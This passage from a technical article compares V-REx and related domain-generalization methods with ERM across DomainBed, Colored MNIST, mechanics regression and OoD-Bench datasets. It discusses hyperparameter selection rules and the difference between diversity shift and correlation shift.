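- **Leave-one-domain-out** retrains with each training environment left out in turn, and picks the settings with the highest average accuracy in the environments left out.
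- **Test-domain validation** picks the network with the highest accuracy on images from the test environment. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz don't consider this a valid way to benchmark, so they allow it only one look at each of the 20 networks, at the end of training.

"In Search of Lost Domain Generalization" argues that a method without a rule for choosing its settings is incomplete. This is a fair criticism of V-REx, whose useful penalty weights differ by many orders of magnitude between tasks. The first study didn't include V-REx, but none of the methods it tested beat ERM's average by more than one point under any rule for choosing settings.

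Krueger and colleagues then ran V-REx on the four cheapest datasets, using training-domain validation. They copied the ERM and IRM results from the first study.

| Accuracy (%) | V-REx | ERM | IRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST | 52.1 ± 0.1 | 52.0 ± 0.1 | 51.8 ± 0.1 |
| VLCS | 77.9 ± 0.5 | 77.4 ± 0.3 | 78.1 ± 0.0 |
| PACS | 85.8 ± 0.6 | 85.7 ± 0.5 | 84.4 ± 1.1 |
| OfficeHome | 66.7 ± 0.5 | 67.5 ± 0.5 | 66.6 ± 1.0 |

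Averaged over the four datasets, V-REx and ERM differ by less than 0.05 points. The standard errors are about half a point for each method, so a true difference of one point on a single dataset would be easy to miss, but a large difference would not.

### Why V-REx scores 52% on Colored MNIST

The 52.1% for V-REx on Colored MNIST is not comparable with the 68.7% from the original experiment, because DomainBed averages over three tasks and only one of them is the original problem. The gap is therefore not evidence of a failed replication. *Fishr* (2021), which proposes a related penalty, gives the score for each task from a later run of DomainBed. In the table, the first column gives how often colour agrees with the label in the held-out environment, and the second gives the same figure for the pooled training images, assuming environments of equal size.

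| Held out | Training images | ERM, training-domain validation | V-REx, training-domain validation | ERM, test-domain validation | V-REx, test-domain validation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 45% | 71.7 | 72.4 | 71.8 | 72.8 |
| 80% | 50% | 72.9 | 72.9 | 72.9 | 73.0 |
| 10% | 85% | 10.0 | 10.2 | 28.7 | 55.2 |
| Average | | 51.5 | 51.8 | 57.8 | 67.0 |

In the first two tasks, the training data includes the reversed environment. Colour then agrees with the label about half of the time overall, so ERM learns shape on its own. The third task is the original one, where V-REx with training-domain validation gets 10.2%, the same score as the colour rule.

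This poor result is largely due to the selection rule. In the two training environments, colour predicts the label correctly for 85% of images and shape for at most 75%, so the rule favours networks that rely on colour. Test-domain validation selects from the same 20 networks and picks some that average 55.2% accuracy. So the penalty worked at least partly in some runs, but the selection rule rejected them.

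Leaving out one training environment at a time doesn't help choose the penalty weight. With only two training environments, each network is retrained on just one. The variance of a single risk is zero, so V-REx becomes ERM and the method can't compare penalty weights. The method also favours networks that rely on colour, because a colour rule learned in either environment is 80% or 90% accurate in the other.

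It can even give poor results on the two easy tasks. There, a network that learns the colour rule in one training environment is at most 20% accurate in the other, so a network that has learned nothing looks better, at 50%. This probably explains why IRM scored 49.3% and 49.5% on these tasks in the first DomainBed study, compared with 72% to 73% under the other two selection rules.

Even 55.2% is well below the 67.2% that V-REx reaches in *Fishr* with the original settings. Batch size is a likely reason, since DomainBed draws batches of 8 to 512 images while the original experiment uses full batches. Similarly, the gradient penalty in *Fishr* reached 34.0% accuracy on the reversed environment when it used each batch separately, and 58.9% when it averaged its statistics over recent batches. Averaging also helped V-REx on Colored MNIST, but not on OfficeHome. These results fit the earlier calculation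 that sampling error in small batches can hide a real gap in risk.

### Earlier tests on photographs and company accounts

Before DomainBed, Krueger and colleagues tested REx on VLCS and PACS with AlexNet, an older and smaller image network. They chose the settings on VLCS using test accuracy, so they printed the VLCS results (73.3% for REx, 72.5% for IRM and 71.6% for ERM) with a line through them. They then applied the same settings to PACS.

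That is a legitimate way to choose settings without test data, although Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz point out that it depends on how closely the two datasets resemble each other. On PACS, REx reached 71.1%, IRM 70.9% and ERM 70.6%. About two thirds of REx's half-point lead over ERM came from sketches, one of the four test sources, where REx scored 59.6% (± 0.8) and ERM 58.4% (± 0.6).

A third test used company accounts instead of images. The task was to predict from 37 financial indicators whether a listed company's value would rise or fall in the following year. The data covered several thousand companies in each year from 2014 to 2018, and each year was an environment. The five years can be split in 20 ways into three for training, one for deciding when to stop training and one for testing.

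| Method | Average accuracy (%) | Worst task (%) | Best task (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 54.6 ± 4.6 | 47.6 | 66.2 |
| IRM | 55.3 ± 5.9 | 45.9 | 67.5 |
| REx | 55.5 ± 6.0 | 47.2 | 68.0 |

The averages aren't significantly different. On individual tasks, REx and IRM behaved almost identically, but both differed substantially from ERM, doing better in some years and worse in others. So the penalty changed what the network learned but didn't help consistently. The test is also easier than real forecasting, since many of the 20 tasks use later years to predict earlier ones.

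### The full DomainBed results

Later versions of DomainBed include V-REx results on all seven datasets. The table combines the figures in *Fishr* with the DomainBed scores for the five image datasets that Eastwood and colleagues used in their comparison with EQRM.

| Accuracy (%) | ERM, training-domain validation | V-REx, training-domain validation | ERM, test-domain validation | V-REx, test-domain validation |
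|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST | 51.5 | 51.8 | 57.8 | 67.0 |
| Rotated MNIST | 98.0 | 97.9 | 97.8 | 97.9 |
| VLCS | 77.5 | 78.3 | 77.6 | 78.1 |
| PACS | 85.5 | 84.9 | 86.7 | 87.2 |
| OfficeHome | 66.5 | 66.4 | 66.4 | 65.7 |
| TerraIncognita | 46.1 | 46.4 | 53.0 | 51.4 |
| DomainNet | 40.9 | 33.6 | 41.3 | 30.1 |
| Average | 66.6 | 65.6 | 68.7 | 68.2 |

ERM's score on OfficeHome fell from 67.5% to 66.5% between the two versions of DomainBed, enough to remove V-REx's deficit in the earlier table. We shouldn't read much into differences of this size.

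Two datasets account for most of the difference in average accuracy between V-REx and ERM. With test-domain validation, V-REx scores 9.2 points higher than ERM on Colored MNIST and 11.2 points lower on DomainNet. On the other five datasets, V-REx averages 76.1% and ERM averages 76.3%.

V-REx's drop in accuracy on DomainNet is too large to be noise. DomainNet ranges from photographs to quick drawings, so some environments are probably much harder than others, and V-REx may be reducing accuracy in the easy ones. Group DRO also shifts weight towards the hardest environment, and it fell to 33.4% with test-domain validation. But IRM should tolerate unequal difficulty, and it did even worse, at 28.0%, so strong penalties may also be interfering with training more generally.

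A penalty can make risks more equal without losing this much accuracy. *Fishr* matches the variance of the gradients across environments, using only the final layer on DomainBed. For one part of that layer, the paper proves that this amounts to matching the environments' mean squared errors, which is V-REx with a different loss. The training risks converged under this penalty on Colored MNIST. With test-domain validation, Fishr still reached 41.8% on DomainNet and beat ERM on all five image collections, by 0.2 to 1.8 points. With training-domain validation, its average over the seven datasets was 67.1%, half a point above ERM's.

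The range from which DomainBed draws its settings also matters, and choosing it is a kind of tuning. *Fishr* reports that when the upper limit on its penalty weight rose from 10,000 to 100,000, accuracy fell from 53.6% to 52.2% on TerraIncognita and rose from 86.9% to 87.5% on PACS. Most of the gaps between V-REx and ERM are no bigger than these changes.

Training-domain validation also tends to produce ties between V-REx and ERM. It selects settings by their accuracy on new images from the training environments, which is roughly what ERM optimizes. When a stronger penalty lowers that accuracy, the rule selects a weaker one, and V-REx with a very small penalty weight is almost the same as ERM. A tie may therefore mean only that the selected penalty had little effect.

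### Regression in mechanics

In *Towards Out of Distribution Generalization for Problems in Mechanics*, Yuan, Park and Lejeune (2022) first excluded any penalty weight so small that training looked the same as under ERM. They then chose among the remaining weights by the model's error on validation data from the training environments. They applied the penalty once ERM's validation error stopped improving.

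Their data come from simulations of a square block of material with a stiff, digit-shaped region inside a softer background. The network takes a map of the stiffness as input and predicts how much energy the block stores when it is stretched in both directions. In training, the digit is 100 or 90 times as stiff as the background. At test ratios of 75 and 50, the digit still hardly deforms, so the stored energy is nearly the same and the shift is mostly in the inputs. At 25 and 10, the digit starts to deform, which changes how the energy depends on the stiffness map. The table gives root mean squared errors for LeNet, a small convolutional network, after averaging the predictions of 15 training runs.

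| Stiffness ratio at test | Standard deviation of the true energy | ERM | REx |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75 | 48.2 | 22.5 | 8.8 |
| 50 | 44.9 | 35.8 | 7.9 |
| 25 | 37.9 | 42.9 | 7.7 |
| 10 | 31.4 | 31.2 | 10.6 |

REx does far better here. At ratios of 25 and 10, it still predicts well, while ERM is about as accurate as always guessing the average energy. REx's gains are less uniform elsewhere. IRM does best with a simpler, fully connected network, and a method that aligns gradients across environments usually does best on a version of the task with letters instead of digits.

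Some of the gain may come from ordinary protection against overfitting. With the fully connected network, ERM's error was 2.0 on its training data and 20.9 on validation data from the same environments. IRM's penalty lowered the validation error to 16.5, so it helped even without a distribution shift.

In a third task, the researchers planted a spurious feature by sampling the blocks so that total stiffness rose with stored energy in one training environment and fell with it in the other. At test, stiffness either fell more steeply with energy or followed its natural pattern. REx was designed for this kind of problem, but it helped only the fully connected network. With LeNet, REx was no better than ERM, whose error was already between 10.9 and 13.2.

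ERM had an advantage in this task that it often lacks, because Yuan and colleagues define it as the sum of the two environments' average losses. The environment with 200 examples therefore counts as much as the one with 9,800. Since total stiffness points in opposite directions in the two environments, this equal weighting already makes total stiffness a less useful shortcut.

### New kinds of input and changing correlations

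The ties on DomainBed may arise because most of its datasets test something other than spurious features. In *OoD-Bench*, Ye, Li and colleagues (2021) distinguish two kinds of shift. In *diversity shift*, the test data have features that never occur in training, such as the style of a sketch when all the training images are photographs. In *correlation shift*, the same features occur in training and test data, but their relation to the label changes, as with colour in Colored MNIST.

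They measure both. Let $p$ and $q$ be the training and test distributions, and let $z$ stand for the features that don't determine the label. If $S$ contains the values of $z$ that occur in only one of the two distributions and $T$ those that occur in both, then

$$D_{\text{div}}=\frac12\int_S |p(z)-q(z)|\,dz,$$

$$D_{\text{cor}}=\frac12\int_T\sqrt{p(z)\,q(z)}\,\sum_y|p(y\mid z)-q(y\mid z)|\,dz.$$

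Both $D_{\text{div}}$ and $D_{\text{cor}}$ range from 0 to 1. Suppose two colours are equally common, and colour agrees with the label 10% of the time in training and 90% at test. Each label's probability given the colour then changes by 0.8, so $D_{\text{cor}}=\frac12\times(0.8+0.8)=0.8$, and $D_{\text{div}}=0$.

For real images $z$ is unknown, so Ye and colleagues train a network to tell training examples from test examples, then estimate the densities of the features it learns. On the colour example, this method gave 0.67 for correlation shift and 0.00 for diversity shift, so it seems to underestimate the size of the shift but identifies the kind correctly. They found that most existing datasets show mainly one kind of shift or the other. PACS, OfficeHome, TerraIncognita and the tumour-detection dataset Camelyon17 show mostly diversity shift.

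REx offers little protection against pure diversity shift, because its extrapolated environments are weighted sums $\sum_e\lambda_eP_e$ of the training distributions. If no training environment contains sketches, every $P_e$ gives them zero probability, and so does any weighted sum. REx might still help a model trained on photographs, paintings and cartoons do better on sketches, but only if the differences among those three happen to resemble the ways sketches differ from them.

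If this explains the ties, V-REx should do better on datasets with correlation shift. Ye and colleagues tested 16 methods on both kinds of dataset and used the smaller ResNet-18 for photographs. NICO contains photographs of animals and vehicles.

| Dataset | Main shift | Validation data | ERM (%) | V-REx (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PACS | Diversity | Training environments | 81.5 ± 0.0 | 81.8 ± 0.1 |
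| OfficeHome | Diversity | Training environments | 63.3 ± 0.2 | 63.5 ± 0.1 |
| TerraIncognita | Diversity | Training environments | 42.6 ± 0.9 | 40.7 ± 0.7 |
| Camelyon17 | Diversity | A separate environment | 94.7 ± 0.1 | 94.1 ± 0.3 |
| Colored MNIST | Correlation | Test environment | 29.9 ± 0.9 | 56.3 ± 1.9 |
| CelebA | Correlation | Test environment | 87.2 ± 0.6 | 87.3 ± 0.2 |
| NICO | Correlation | A separate environment | 72.1 ± 1.6 | 71.5 ± 2.3 |

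V-REx and group DRO were the only methods that ranked above ERM on the correlation datasets, and both ranked below it on the diversity datasets. But V-REx's advantage on the correlation datasets came entirely from Colored MNIST. It did no better than ERM on the photographs in CelebA and NICO, even though its settings for CelebA were chosen with test data.

### What a tie with ERM means

*Fishr* concludes that V-REx and IRM perform poorly on real datasets, but Ye and colleagues think the choice of datasets may explain why specialized methods seem no better than ERM. *Rethinking GA2Ms* (2026) still uses the distinction between the two shifts to describe what benchmarks test, and it attributes correlation shift to a hidden variable related to both the label and some of the features.

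Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, who built DomainBed, also had doubts about its datasets. They note that, except in Colored MNIST, the environment changes what the images look like but probably not how they relate to their labels. They ask why a network trained on photographs should be able to classify cartoons, when anyone who wanted that could label a few cartoons.

This is a good reason to discount the ties on PACS and OfficeHome as evidence about spurious features. The ties on CelebA and NICO are harder to discount, but they could mean either that V-REx failed to remove a harmful shortcut or that the shortcut barely reduced ERM's accuracy. On Colored MNIST we can distinguish these cases, because a network that never sees colour reaches 73%. We know of no such ceiling for photographs, and Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz leave open how to establish one. None of the 15 specialized methods beat ERM by more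 than 0.3 points on CelebA, so there may have been little to gain.

Waterbirds is a clearer case, because the shortcut is known to hurt ERM's accuracy on the rare groups. V-REx did worse than ERM on it in Bai and colleagues' test. But that test used the two backgrounds as environments, so each environment's loss averaged a rare group with a common one. V-REx needs environments in which the strength of the shortcut varies, and natural datasets aren't necessarily divided that way.

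Better networks have done far more for accuracy on PACS than the penalty has:

| PACS accuracy (%) | ERM | V-REx |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet (Krueger and colleagues, early runs) | 70.6 | 71.1 |
| ResNet-18 (Ye and colleagues) | 81.5 | 81.8 |
| ResNet-50 (Krueger and colleagues, DomainBed) | 85.7 | 85.8 |

Other parts of the training changed as well, but accuracy rose by 15 points from the first row to the last, while V-REx never led by more than half a point. But a strong pretrained network doesn't remove the original problem. With the CLIP features that Bai and colleagues used, ERM still relied on colour in Colored MNIST. Good features make a cartoon dog easier to recognize, but the classifier on top of them still uses whatever best predicts the label in training.

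Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz suggest medical images from different hospitals as a more realistic test. V-REx scored slightly below ERM on Camelyon17, a dataset of this kind. But Ye and colleagues estimate that the hospitals in Camelyon17 differ mainly through diversity shift, so even this result is weak evidence about whether V-REx can remove a harmful shortcut from natural data.
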